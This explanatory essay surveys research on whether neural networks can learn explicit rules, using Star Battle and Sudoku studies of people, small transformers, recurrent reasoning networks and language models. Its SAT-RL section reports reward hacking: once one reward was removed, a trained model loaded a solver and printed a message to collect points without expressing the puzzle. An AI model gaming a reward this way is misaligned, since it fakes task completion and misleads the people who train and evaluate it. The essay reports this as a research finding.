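# Can neural networks learn explicit rules, set subgoals and teach themselves?

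## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, whereas a conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote. Neural networks can recognize objects, play games, translate and write. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether they can also reason like a trained mathematician, who works towards a goal in steps, using rules they could explain to someone else. The dispute began among cognitive scientists, some of whom (the connectionists) proposed neural networks as models of the human mind.

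James McClelland of Stanford University and DeepMind, one of the early connectionists, returned to the question in a short essay, *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022). He argued that networks might learn to reason explicitly if people taught them roughly as schools and families teach children, and that the networks might also need new mechanisms.

### From schooling to goals

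McClelland starts from the premise that logic, mathematics and computer science are cultural inventions, and that the ability to think with them depends on long immersion in schools. He does not defend this at length in the essay, but the slides of an earlier talk, *What will it take to solve human cognitive development?*, list some of the evidence he had in mind. The psychologist Alexander Luria reported that people from non-literate cultures did not engage in hypothetical or deductive reasoning, and Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found that people in such cultures appealed to authority and precedent. Somebody who declines to draw a conclusion from a stranger's premises may lack the skill, or may see no reason to treat the premises as settled. On either reading, schooling changes what people do with an argument, which is most of what McClelland needs to show.

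McClelland goes on to argue that if people learn formal thought in school, networks should learn it in similar settings, which involve more than drills in symbol manipulation. His example is a proof of the Pythagorean theorem by the psychologist Roger Shepard. Four copies of a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b and long side c fit inside a square with sides of length a + b. In one layout, the triangles leave two square gaps, with areas a² and b². In another, each triangle sits in a corner of the big square, leaving a single tilted gap with four sides of length c. This gap looks the same after a quarter-turn, so it is a square with area c². The triangles cover the same area in both layouts, so the total area of the gaps is also the same, and a² + b² = c². A reader follows most of this by picturing sliding triangles. Textbooks also mix words, diagrams and formulas, and McClelland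 infers that networks should learn from such material and, in time, perceive and manipulate diagrams themselves.

McClelland did not expect good material to be enough. Programmers set the objectives for the networks of 2022, chiefly to maximize a reward or to predict one part of the input from another. People take on a goal under constraints, talk with others about how to reach it, and sometimes state a general principle along the way. Small children do this when they bake cookies or build an ice cream parlor out of Lego. A mathematician does a longer version of this when first proving an intermediate result. That result is a *subgoal*, which a solver sets itself because reaching it brings the final goal nearer. McClelland adds that a goal-directed learner must judge how well its present situation meets the goal, try again after a failure, and extend its skills through work with others, practice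 and *self-teaching*. Here, self-teaching means improving through practice that the learner carries out, and partly chooses, itself.

The last step concerns architecture, the layout of the network. In people, connected regions in the frontal and parietal lobes keep behavior directed towards a goal, and McClelland suspects that artificial systems will need some counterpart to this cognitive control. Several innovations beyond the transformer, the design behind current language models, might be necessary, though he calls this a hunch.

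The essay reports no experiment. It combines a proposal about experience with a guess about network design, and one could be right and the other wrong. Well-arranged teaching might be enough with existing designs, or it might fail until somebody adds a missing component. Networks might also learn explicit reasoning in a way McClelland did not describe, for example by training on very large amounts of text. That outcome would weaken his claim most, because he ties the ability to teaching and joint activity. His long-term standard is the work of people like Newton and Darwin, who found their problems as well as solving them, and it is well beyond any of these outcomes.

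### A puzzle with a pencil

To show what he means by explicit goal-directed thinking, McClelland asks readers to try a puzzle called Two Not Touch, also known as Star Battle. The puzzle is a square grid divided into regions by heavy lines. The solver must place marks so that every row, column and region contains exactly two, and no two marks touch, even diagonally.

Suppose a region consists of three cells in a straight line and needs two marks. Marking the middle cell would put two marks side by side, which the rules forbid, so the marks go at the two ends and the middle cell stays empty. This holds for every such region in every puzzle, whichever way the region lies.

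Now suppose that a region of any length lies entirely inside one column. The region must hold two marks, and the whole column may hold only two, so every cell of the column outside the region must stay empty. The solver can conclude this without knowing where in the region the marks will go.

A solver who understands the reason behind a pattern can apply that reason to other patterns. Two regions that lie wholly inside the same two columns use up all four of those columns' marks, so the rest of both columns is empty. The same reasoning works with regions and columns swapped. *Solving a Two Not Touch Puzzle*, by the puzzle's maker, who publishes as Krazydad, gives an example in which the rightmost column has no marks yet and all its open cells belong to a single region. Both of the region's marks must then go in that column, so the solver can rule out the region's other cells. Someone who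 had only memorized what a full column looks like would have to learn each of these cases separately.

Both arguments about columns find cells that must stay empty, but neither places a mark. For McClelland, the subgoal is to find all the cells that cannot contain a mark and put a dot in each. The rules of the puzzle don't require dots, but they help because a row, column or region with all but two of its cells dotted has only one solution left. Krazydad gives beginners the same advice and warns them not to place marks by guessing.

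In a ten-by-ten grid, an upright three-cell region that doesn't touch the edge must have its two marks at its ends. These fill the column's allowance, so the column's other eight cells are empty. The marks also rule out every cell they touch in the neighboring columns, five on each side. That settles twenty cells, eighteen of them empty, and each new dot may leave another region with only two places for its marks.

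### Using a rule, stating it, teaching it

McClelland says that many people notice the rule about three-cell regions on their first try and can explain why it holds, and that someone who discovers the dotting approach can pass it on in a sentence. Noticing a rule, explaining why it holds and passing on a method are separate achievements, and a learner could manage one without the others.

Using a rule means acting in accordance with it on new instances. A network can do this without being given the rule, as an older experiment in McClelland's talk slides shows. In Robert Siegler's balance-scale task, a child sees weights on either side of a pivot and predicts which side will go down. Some children answer as if they followed the rule "the side with more weight goes down", and more advanced ones also consider distance when the weights are equal. McClelland trained four small networks on such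 problems and counted a network as following a rule if at least 20 of its 24 test answers matched it. After an initial delay, the networks matched one of the rules 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for children. Nobody had given the networks a rule, and they had no words to report one. They had an *implicit skill*, which is reliable performance that the learner cannot put into words. McClelland listed as one shortcoming of such models that they "do not benefit from explicit instruction".

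An *explicit rule* is a general statement that a learner can put into words, apply to new instances and pass on to others. Stating a rule requires more than solving puzzles well, and good solvers do not always do it. Krazydad opens *Advanced Strategies for Two Not Touch Puzzles* by restating "more formally" two rules that his earlier tutorials had covered only informally. He introduces the word "container" to cover rows, columns and regions, so that a solver can state one rule where several would otherwise be needed.

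Teaching a rule requires more than stating it, because the test is whether another solver improves. An accurate statement can fail to teach if it leaves out the reason or comes at the wrong moment. Language models can also state a rule before they are able to use it. A model that has read many puzzle tutorials may recite a rule correctly and then break it on the next grid, so a fluent statement is not evidence of use. Using, stating and teaching a rule must therefore be checked separately for each system.

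### Weights and context

How a network could hold a rule depends on how it learns. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two critics of connectionism, describes networks in a way that still applies. A network consists of many simple units. Each unit adds up the activity that reaches it from other units and changes its state according to the sum. Every connection has a *weight*, a number that strengthens or weakens what passes along it. Learning changes the weights. In the usual method, backpropagation, the training program compares the network's output with the desired one and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, the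 weights were the only memory.

A transformer turns each word of its input into a list of numbers, which is at first the same wherever the word appears. A mechanism called attention then updates the list at each position using other positions, in proportion to their relevance, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a text about rivers than in one about loans. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) describes the first list as coming purely from the weights, with the attention layers adding information from the context.

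This gives a language model two ways to learn. *In-weight learning* changes the connection strengths, so it persists. *In-context learning* uses material in the current input and leaves the weights unchanged. A network trained on thousands of solved grids might absorb the pattern of three-cell regions into its weights. A model with Krazydad's tutorial at the top of its input might apply the same rule immediately, but would retain nothing of it once the input was gone. The inner workings of the two are closer than these examples suggest. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed mathematically that a transformer block with a context computes the same result as one with slightly updated weights and no context. That update lasts only as long as the context does. A context memory starts afresh with each input, according to *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), while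 further training of the whole network writes into a fixed number of bits that new and old knowledge must share.

What a model can do with a fact depends partly on whether it learned the fact in training or reads it in context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, including McClelland (2025), tested this with one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities. They fine-tuned a model (that is, trained it further) on sentences that gave the name before the description, then supplied the description and tested whether the model preferred the right name. Accuracy was close to zero, but it was nearly perfect when the same sentences were in the model's context. However, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on a different dataset, where the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge. And when the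 researchers had a model write out further inferences in context and added these to the training data, the fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrities as a model with the sentences in context.

People and animals often pick up information that is of no use at the time and apply it later to a different task. In *Latent learning*, a second study from the same group, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that learning in weights mostly doesn't allow this, and that a memory for particular episodes could make up for it by bringing the relevant experience back into context. Their system did generalize better with such a memory on many of their tests. But they used "oracle" retrieval, which means they made sure the system got the right experience, whereas a learner outside the laboratory would have to find it for itself.

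A model that learns from context may learn a rule, or only a set of examples to compare new cases with. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that which one it learns depends on the training. Transformers in the paper's experiments tended to compare new cases with examples when the information was in context, and to use rules when it was in the weights. Large models trained on natural language relied more on rules in context, perhaps because language itself favours rule use.

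### Symbols in the head or on paper

Fodor and Pylyshyn would have regarded all this as beside the point, because they objected to networks as a theory of mind. Their argument rests on what they called the systematicity of thought. Anyone who understands the sentence "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". If we had learned English from a phrase book, people would often understand one such sentence but not the other, because a person can learn any entry without the rest. This doesn't happen, so speakers must build sentences out of parts that they can recombine. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to thoughts. If anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other, the two mental representations must share their parts, and the mind must contain something like a language with a grammar. A network might still be the hardware that runs this language,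 but the psychological theory would then be about the symbols. Brian McLaughlin later put the challenge as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*: a connectionist either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by building a language of thought, which is not a rival theory.

The connectionists' best answer was already in print in *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a 1986 book chapter by David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton. They asked how people manage logic and mathematics if their basic mental operations are not logical. They proposed that people are good at recognizing patterns, predicting the results of their actions and manipulating their surroundings, and that formal reasoning combines these abilities. Hardly anyone can see the product of 343 × 822 at a glance, but a schoolchild can write one number under the other and see that a 6 belongs beneath the 3 and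 the 2. Writing the 6 changes the page, and the changed page shows what to do next, so a hard abstract problem becomes a series of easy perceptual ones. They called this "real symbol processing" and suspected that it was the main kind people do.

With practice, people learn to imagine the page and work on the imagined version. They can also remember an instruction and give it to themselves. On this account, the symbols began outside the head, most people get them ready-made from their culture, and teaching symbols is one important task of schools. McClelland's 2022 essay turns recognizably the same idea into a proposal for training machines.

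The chapter also contains a small working model, a network of 67 units that played tic-tac-toe. A second copy stood in for the opponent, so the two could run through a game with no outside player, which looks like an early form of mental practice. But the model's designers had built the units that detect an open line or a threat and had set how strongly each one favored a move, so the network had learned neither the goal nor the tactics. The chapter calls its wider ideas "highly speculative and detached from any particular PDP model" (PDP, parallel distributed processing, was its name for the approach). On subgoals, it says only that it is not difficult to imagine how a network could learn to set them.

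Andrew Lampinen, who led the two 2025 studies, has since revived the 1986 account in a blog post, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. He points out that even adults may match the systematic answer only 70 to 90 percent of the time when they learn something new. In his own experiment, people worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then scored near chance on questions about the general rules. These results are fair evidence that people find formal reasoning hard, but weaker evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose main example was understanding simple sentences, which people do not fail at. The models that could not get from a description back to a name are a closer match for the phrase book, though not an exact one, because they could handle sentences in either order and their problem was retrieving the fact when given the description.

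Language models can now do something like the schoolchild's written multiplication. In an example from *SAT-RL* (2026), a model works on a one-star puzzle related to McClelland's, with seven rows and some blocked cells. It writes the constraints as a formula for a solver program, corrects the formula after a faulty attempt, and obtains a valid arrangement. Lampinen would call the solver a tool and credit the intelligence to the model that used it. A critic could reply that the solver did the part that required logic. Since the two can agree on every detail of what happened, it makes sense to describe exactly what the model and the solver each did before arguing over the credit.

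### What to ask of each case

McClelland, writing about the systems of 2022, noted that transformers trained on web pages and scientific articles had reached a new level in mathematics but still struggled to build an argument over several steps. That description is now dated. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) gave models released since 2022 the same test, on 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Models from before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles. OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, solved 3.0 percent, and success rates rose steeply from November 2025.

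These rates show that newer models can use rules over many steps, but not how the models came by the ability, which is what McClelland's claim is about. The same four questions therefore apply to each case that follows. Who supplied the goal, and did the system set any subgoals of its own? A person solving a newspaper puzzle takes the goal from the puzzle's maker and may think of using the dots without help. Who supplied the rules? The basic ones are printed beside the grid, and the rule about three-cell regions comes from the solver's own reasoning or from a tutorial. Where did the feedback come from? A careful solver notices a contradiction in the grid, while a network in training usually depends on an answer key. Who supplied the memory? The solver has the dots on the page, and a language model may have its weights, its context, or notes kept by software that somebody else wrote.

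## A Sudoku strategy taught to people and to small transformers

McClelland and his colleagues have taught the same puzzle strategy to people and to neural networks, which allows a closer comparison than most. The strategy, known as the *hidden single*, comes from Sudoku, in which a solver fills a square grid so that every row, column and marked box contains each digit exactly once. Players call any row, column or box a *house*. The usual grid is nine by nine, but the six-by-six grid below is enough to show the strategy. Its boxes are two rows high and three columns wide, and its digits run from 1 to 6.

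| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | | 5 | | | | |
| **Row 2** | | | | | 3 | |
| **Row 3** | 3 | | | | | |
| **Row 4** | | | | | | |
| **Row 5** | | ? | | | | |
| **Row 6** | | | | | | 3 |

Suppose the solver wants to place the 3 in column 2. The top cell already holds a 5. The cell in row 2 can't be a 3, because that row has one. The cells in rows 3 and 4 share a box with the 3 on the left edge, and the bottom cell shares row 6 with the 3 in the corner. Only the cell with the question mark is left, so the 3 goes there. Players call this answer hidden because a solver who looked only at that cell could rule out only the 5. Without the 3 in the corner, the bottom cell could also be a 3, and the argument would fail.

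If only one cell in a house can take a digit, the digit must go there. This rule holds for every digit and every house. It involves no arithmetic, so letters would work as well as digits.

### One worked puzzle, then sixty-four new ones

In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2024) studied how people learn such a rule. They recruited adults in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs and screened out those who reported or showed some experience with Sudoku. Of the 1,985 people who entered, 271 novices remained. They earned a bonus for each puzzle they solved at the first attempt.

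Each novice worked through a tutorial on a single nine-by-nine puzzle, with one house colored blue and the cell to be solved colored green. After one sentence on the rules of Sudoku, the tutorial avoided general statements. It referred to "the purple cell" or to a particular 1, and didn't suggest that the reasoning would apply to other puzzles. The novice eliminated the cells of the blue house one at a time, clicking on the digit that ruled each one out, until only the green cell remained. A wrong click brought up an explanation, and the novice had to correct the mistake before moving on.

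The tutorial then repeated the exercise with a digit that could go in the green cell but could also go somewhere else in the blue house. Every puzzle in the study contained such a *distractor*. It appeared three times in the grid, as often as the right answer, so someone who only counted digits could narrow the choice to two and would then guess right half the time.

Twenty-five practice puzzles followed. They all used the same row or column and the same green cell as the tutorial, and their answers came from the same four digits. After a mistake, the program showed why that answer was wrong in that grid, for example that an 8 could also go in the blue cell. The 64 test puzzles varied the digits, the position of the green cell, and whether the house was a row or a column. Only one in sixteen matched the practice puzzles in all these respects. People had one attempt and two minutes for each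 test puzzle, and the program told them only whether their answer was right.

Nam and McClelland classed novices as *solvers* if their practice record implied an accuracy above 80 percent by the last practice puzzle. About a third of the novices, 88 people, met this standard. Most of the other 183 settled on guessing between the two frequent digits and were still guessing at the end of the test, though some found the method late.

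The solvers found the valid method quickly. Nam and McClelland estimated when each did so by fitting a statistical model that attributed every answer to one of four strategies. Picking any digit succeeds one time in nine, avoiding digits already in the house one time in six, choosing between the two frequent digits one time in two, and the valid method every time apart from slips. By this estimate, 35 percent of the solvers used the valid method from the first practice puzzle, 55 percent by the third and 94 percent by the tenth. These timings are approximate, because a run of right answers may begin with a lucky guess and because Nam and McClelland assumed that nobody goes back to a worse strategy.

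The solvers were able to apply what they had learned to the test puzzles. New digits made no measurable difference to their accuracy or speed. Switching from columns to rows, or the reverse, raised the average time from about 20 seconds to about 24 in the first sixteen test puzzles, and accuracy probably fell a little as well. Later in the test, the slowdown shrank to 3.5 percent. The timings fit two explanations. The solvers may have learned a method for columns and adapted it to rows by analogy, or they may have had a general method from the start and needed a moment to apply it in the other direction.

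### What the solvers could say

After the test, the participants solved one more puzzle and described their strategy so that somebody else could copy it. Nam and McClelland compared 80 solvers, who had stayed accurate throughout the test, with 42 guessers, who had kept guessing between the two frequent digits. Both groups included only people who got the last puzzle right. Counting each verdict separately, two raters judged 79 percent of the solvers' descriptions valid, against 12 percent of the guessers'. Neither rater found any of the solvers' descriptions plainly wrong, but a quarter of them struck at least one rater as vague or incomplete.

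Both raters accepted the descriptions given by 60 solvers. During practice, these solvers were slightly less accurate than the 20 who gave vaguer descriptions, at 87.3 percent against 91.8, but they were more accurate in the test, at 95.2 percent against 92.1. One would expect this if working out an explanation takes some effort early on and helps later with unfamiliar puzzles. Earlier research found that students who explain worked examples to themselves transfer more of what they learn. But the test gap is three points between two fairly small groups, and a third factor, such as care in reading the feedback, could produce both good descriptions and good transfer.

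A description written afterwards is also uncertain evidence of how the writer solved the puzzles. Some people may have reasoned in explicit steps but, after 89 puzzles, left the steps that had become automatic out of their descriptions. Others may have learned to see the answer without formulating a rule, and put one together only when answering the questionnaire. Nam and McClelland raise both possibilities, and add that people in the second group might sincerely believe they had followed the rule all along. Asking participants to think aloud during practice would have given more direct evidence of how they solved the puzzles, though talking might have changed how they learned.

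Most solvers in the study could both use the rule and state it, but a minority could use it and stated it poorly. The study did not test whether solvers could teach the rule. The prompt asked them for instructions that somebody else could follow, but raters judged the instructions by reading them, and no new novices tried to learn from them.

### Algebra, geometry and the solvers

McClelland argues more broadly that formal reasoning comes from schooling, and the questionnaire results support this. None of the 40 people who reported taking neither algebra nor geometry in high school was a solver, though about 13 would have been at the overall success rate. Among nine mathematics subjects, only those two independently predicted how many puzzles a person solved. Years of education alone accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the two courses raised this to about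 17 percent.

Chance probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but the gap is still only a correlation, because nobody assigned the participants to algebra classes. People who find it easy to keep several relations in mind may be more likely both to take algebra and to solve these puzzles, since finding a hidden single requires relating several copies of a digit to several empty cells. Family background or familiarity with tests could also contribute. Adults of around 39 who have never taken up Sudoku may also differ from other adults in ways that affect both their schooling and their interest in puzzles. The study also relied on participants' memory of the courses they took.

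Nam and McClelland suspect that schooling strengthens abstract reasoning and that cognitive control helps people benefit from school. They point out that scores on intelligence tests, including tests of abstract relations, rose sharply over the twentieth century as education spread. That makes an effect of schooling plausible, but showing one for this strategy would require teaching geometry to a random half of a group of novices and then giving the whole group the tutorial.

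### The same strategy in a three-layer transformer

For comparison, Nam and McClelland trained a recurrent relational network, a design that other researchers had already brought to expert level on full Sudoku puzzles. They trained it on the same narrow range of puzzles that people had practiced on, and it needed about 100,000 presentations, drawn from 300 different puzzles, to learn them. It failed completely when the answer or the distractor was a digit that had not had that role in training, a change that had not slowed people down.

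The failure concerns *out-of-distribution generalization*, correct performance on kinds of cases left out of training. McClelland's group had made some progress with it in 2022. Small transformers learned the hidden single from a narrow range of examples and applied it outside that range. Unlike the human solvers, they could do this only if the researchers kept mixing in practice on simpler component skills that covered every kind of puzzle.

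Abdool, Nam and McClelland, in *Continual Learning and Out of Distribution Generalization in a Systematic Reasoning Task*, a workshop paper from 2023, tried to do without it. They used six-by-six grids and taught three tasks in order:

- **Full house.** Are all the other cells in the house filled with other digits? If so, the digit in question must go in the remaining cell.
- **Can contain.** Could a given cell hold a given digit, or is the cell already full, or the digit already present in its row, column or box?
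- **Hidden single.** Go through the other cells of the house, as in the full-house task, and ask of each one whether it can contain the digit. If none can, the digit belongs in the target cell.

In each hidden-single problem, the network received the grid, the target cell, the house and a digit. It wrote "yes" or "no" for each of the other five cells in the house, then a verdict, then the digit again. In every training problem with a "no" verdict, the digit fitted the target cell but could also have gone elsewhere, so the network could not succeed just by checking the target cell for clashes. The five smaller questions are subgoals in the sense of McClelland's essay, but the researchers chose them and gave the network correct sequences to imitate.

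The network practiced the two component tasks with every digit and every kind of house, but the researchers trained it on a narrower range of hidden singles. In the hardest version, the digit in question was always 1 or 2 and the house was always a column or a box. They then tested the network on hidden singles in rows, with the digits 3 to 6. It had practiced with rows and those digits only in the component tasks.

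Abdool and colleagues ran each version ten times from different random starting weights. They tested each run on 1,000 held-out problems, every 50 updates at first and every 250 later, and recorded its best score and its average over the last 10,000 updates. The average matters more because nobody using the network in practice would know when to stop training to get the best score. The researchers called a version reliable if all ten runs finished at 90 percent or better.

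The baseline was a three-layer transformer that represented each cell and each word as a list of 90 numbers. It learned the strategy well when its training covered all digits and houses. When training covered only some of them, it still solved new problems of the familiar kind almost without error, but it scored only 30.6 percent on held-out kinds, even in the mildest case, with two digits left out. Random guessing would get half the verdicts right, so the score presumably also required the written steps or the final digit to be correct.

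The baseline struggled partly because it represented a 3 on the board and a 3 in the question with unrelated sets of numbers, so it had to learn for each digit separately that the two were the same. The researchers gave each digit the same representation in both places. They also used a separate mechanism to encode the board and lengthened the lists from 90 numbers to 252. Finally, they added synaptic intelligence, a method that estimates how much each weight contributed to earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones. Without it, learning about columns and boxes could overwrite what the network had learned about rows.

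The protection made the largest difference. When both the digit and the type of house were new, versions without it typically scored 3 percent or less. The version with all these changes scored 97.4 percent and was the only one to meet the standard of reliability in the hardest test. Its runs first passed 90 percent on held-out problems after an average of 104 updates, or about 20,000 examples. Other versions often reached 90 percent within a thousand updates, then slowly lost the ability as they kept practicing on the narrow range. People stayed accurate over 64 test puzzles, but their puzzles were varied, so the comparison is not exact.

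Set against the ten puzzles or fewer that most human solvers needed, 20,000 examples is a poor result, and Abdool and colleagues present it as one. Neither number includes the preparation. Before its first hidden single, the network had gone through 70,000 updates on the component tasks, at 192 examples each, which comes to more than 13 million presentations. The people arrived with a lifetime of language and, in the solvers' case, some algebra or geometry. They also received something the network could not use at all, an explanation of each mistake in words. McClelland's proposal gives a large part to explanation, and only the human half of this comparison tested it. (Later experiments, on other tasks, have given explanations to networks.)

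The two network studies give conflicting evidence on McClelland's guess about architecture. In the 2022 study, a better mix of training tasks was enough, whereas the 2023 study succeeded by changing the network and its learning method. The 2023 paper acknowledges that some of these changes look tailored to Sudoku and may not suit a model that must learn many different tasks. It suggests that a network might first learn from material in its context, then store the result in a fast memory and gradually transfer it to the weights.

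### Whole puzzles, and a smaller grid

In these experiments, the cell and the house where the strategy would work were chosen in advance, whereas a player facing a full puzzle has to find them. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) gives examples of a model failing at this step. The model fills in a hard cell incorrectly while an easy one is available elsewhere in the grid.

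Since 2025, researchers have had more success on full puzzles with *recurrent reasoning networks*. These repeatedly apply the same group of layers to an internal state, revising a draft of the whole solution without writing steps in words. The best known are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million weights, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with 7 million. HRM learned from 1,000 very hard puzzles and altered copies of them, and solved 55 percent of new puzzles of the same difficulty. The language models that HRM's makers tried on these puzzles in 2025 solved none.

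In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) trained HRM, TRM and a network of their own on nine-by-nine Sudoku grids, then tested them on four-by-four grids, which most people would find trivial. HRM solved 64 percent of the large puzzles and TRM solved 72 percent, but neither solved any of the 288 small ones. The new network solved 95 percent of the small puzzles. Freinschlag and colleagues conclude that HRM and TRM "did not learn the intrinsic Sudoku rules".

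That may be right, but the smaller grid changes the form of the input as well as the size of the problem. These networks receive a grid as a single line of cells. The cell directly below another comes nine places later in a nine-by-nine grid, but four places later in a four-by-four grid. A network could have correctly learned that cells nine places apart share a column, which would be wrong on the smaller grid. HRM and TRM encode each cell's place along the line. The new network encodes its row and column separately, so cells in the same column share a column encoding on both grids.

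The new network also differs in how it handles digits. Its design guarantees that swapping all the 1s and 4s in a puzzle swaps them in the network's solution and changes nothing else. Either difference, or both, could explain its success. Freinschlag and colleagues tested each network with the other's kind of position code. TRM solved 76.5 percent of the nine-by-nine puzzles with separate row and column positions, and their own network solved 95.4 percent with positions along a line. But they don't report these hybrids' scores on four-by-four puzzles, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

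The result shows that what HRM and TRM learned is tied to one layout. An explicit rule about rows and columns would apply to other layouts too, at least for a learner who had been told where the rows and columns were, which the networks had not been. The new network reached 95 percent, but its designers built in the fact that digits are interchangeable, whereas the people in the tutorial study treated them as interchangeable without being told. On larger grids, the network filled in about half the missing cells at sixteen by sixteen and a third at twenty-five by twenty-five, but it solved no puzzle completely.

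A better test keeps the format and changes only the difficulty. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave HRM ordinary nine-by-nine grids that were almost finished, with a single row or even a single cell blank. Anyone who knows that a row contains each digit once can fill a single blank at a glance. HRM reached and kept the right solution on only about 75 percent of these puzzles. Sometimes it found the answer and then changed it on later passes. Occasionally it got a grid with one blank cell completely wrong, and since nothing in its design preserves the given digits, it could overwrite those too. A change of format can't explain these failures, so they are much stronger evidence that HRM had not learned a general rule.

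The cause seems to be HRM's training. It was trained only on very hard puzzles, and each pass was trained to produce the finished grid directly, so it had little training in leaving a nearly complete solution alone. When Ren and Liu added a partly solved copy of each training puzzle, the failures on easy grids disappeared, and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0 to 59.9 percent. The network's internal states also began to follow nearly the same path for puzzles with the same cells blank, whatever the digits, which Ren and Liu interpret as a sign of more general rules. Mixing easy and hard problems is a modest form of what McClelland recommended, and it fixed the failures on easy grids without any change to the network's design.

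On a typical hard puzzle, HRM's draft stays wrong for many passes and then abruptly becomes correct, or it settles on a wrong solution with few conflicts. Ren and Liu describe this as guessing. They raised accuracy to 96.9 percent largely by giving the network more guesses, using altered versions of the same puzzle and several trained copies of the network. A person stuck on a wrong solution could look for a conflict, such as a row with two 7s, as the tutorial's first exercise taught novices to do.

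### Checking a step before taking the next

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, trained very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million weights, to look for their own mistakes. ("CoT" stands for *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer.) At each step, the model fills in some cells of a Sudoku grid and then marks the step as right or wrong. If it marks the step wrong, the surrounding program restores the previous grid and the model tries again. In a variant with backtracking, if several attempts in a row are rejected, the program also rejects the step before them.

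The marks don't have to be very accurate to help. Suppose a model takes a correct step 80 percent of the time, and wrongly rejects 30 percent of correct steps and accepts 30 percent of incorrect ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 56 correct steps and 6 incorrect ones, so about 90 percent of the steps it keeps are correct. Over ten steps, the chance of making no mistake rises from 11 percent to 36 percent. Yu and colleagues prove, for a simplified problem with unlimited attempts, that checking improves accuracy exactly when the two error rates add up to less than 100 percent. Marking steps at random makes no difference, because the two rates then add up to 100 percent.

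The model learned the marks by training on its own attempts, which a program called a *verifier* had labeled right or wrong. This training made it better at both choosing steps and judging them. Yu and colleagues then rewarded the models for correct final answers. That raised their scores on familiar kinds of problem and could make them check more often, but did little to reduce their errors in checking. A model that often stops to reconsider may therefore be no better at detecting its mistakes.

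McClelland wanted a system that judges how well its current situation meets its goal. Once trained, these models do a little of that, but their standard came from the researchers' verifier, and a separate program stores the earlier grids. Unlike HRM, they also commit to one partial solution at a time, which someone else can inspect.

### Language models, alone and with a solver

Language models have learned something about Sudoku from text, and grid size affects them differently than it affects HRM and TRM. In tests by Freinschlag and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B solved every four-by-four puzzle, where HRM and TRM had failed. Without outside tools, it solved about 22 percent of a sample of nine-by-nine puzzles and produced no solutions for larger ones. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that can apply the rules in any layout but loses track over many steps.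 GPT-OSS-20B is a small model from 2025, and newer ones do better.

*SAT-RL* reports scores for 2026 models on 539 grid puzzles. A third are Star Battle, the puzzle McClelland used as his example, or one of two versions of Sudoku. The rest range from magic squares to crosswords. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 86.1 percent of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 81.4 percent. The paper pools the results, so they don't show whether a model did much better on Sudoku than on Star Battle.

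The paper's main experiment trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write a puzzle's constraints as a program and pass them to a solver. The model initially scored 42.7 percent on the grid puzzles. With ordinary tool-use training, which rewarded correct answers and programs that ran, it scored 38.6 percent. With training aimed at solvers, it scored 53.4 percent, even though the puzzles used for reinforcement learning came from a different collection and only required determining whether a set of conditions could be met. This was still well below the scores of the larger models, which had no such training.

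The two kinds of training differed partly in what they rewarded. In the solver training, a model also scored points when its formula was logically equivalent to the correct one. When the researchers removed this reward, the model loaded the solver, printed a message saying so, and collected the points for a working program without stating the problem. It still answered most of the training-type questions correctly, so the researchers could tell whether it had expressed the rules only by checking the formula.

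A correct formula is close to an explicit rule, because the model has to express "exactly two stars in every row" in a general form that the solver can use without further help. But the puzzle already supplies these basic rules. A solver searches through possible arrangements and does not need the hidden single strategy, so a model that relies on a solver does not need to discover it.

Researchers also can't strictly repeat the tutorial study with these models. Nam and McClelland turned away 1,714 people because they already knew Sudoku, but a language model trained on the web has almost certainly been trained on explanations of hidden singles. If it applies the strategy after one worked example, it may have learned the rule from that example or from its training data.

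## New rules from a few examples, after practice on many small grammars

Made-up languages avoid that problem. If researchers invent the words and reassign their meanings for every learner, no learner can have seen the rules before. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used such languages to test whether a network could learn a rule from a couple of examples and immediately combine it with others.

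They meant the experiment as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued 35 years earlier that networks could not explain why anyone who understands one combination of words also understands related ones. Networks had mostly done poorly on tests inspired by that argument. In one of these tests, SCAN, a network learns to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions (WALK WALK). It sees "jump" only on its own in training, and is then tested on commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer trained in the usual way got 99 percent of these wrong.

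### Four colors and three functions

In Lake and Baroni's languages, a phrase stands for a row of colored circles. Suppose "dax" means red, "wif" means green, and "dax fep" means red red red. Then "wif fep" presumably means green green green, because "fep" makes the preceding color appear three times. But from this one example, "fep" could also mean "add two reds". A second example, such as "lug fep" for blue blue blue, rules that out. Lake and Baroni gave two examples of each function.

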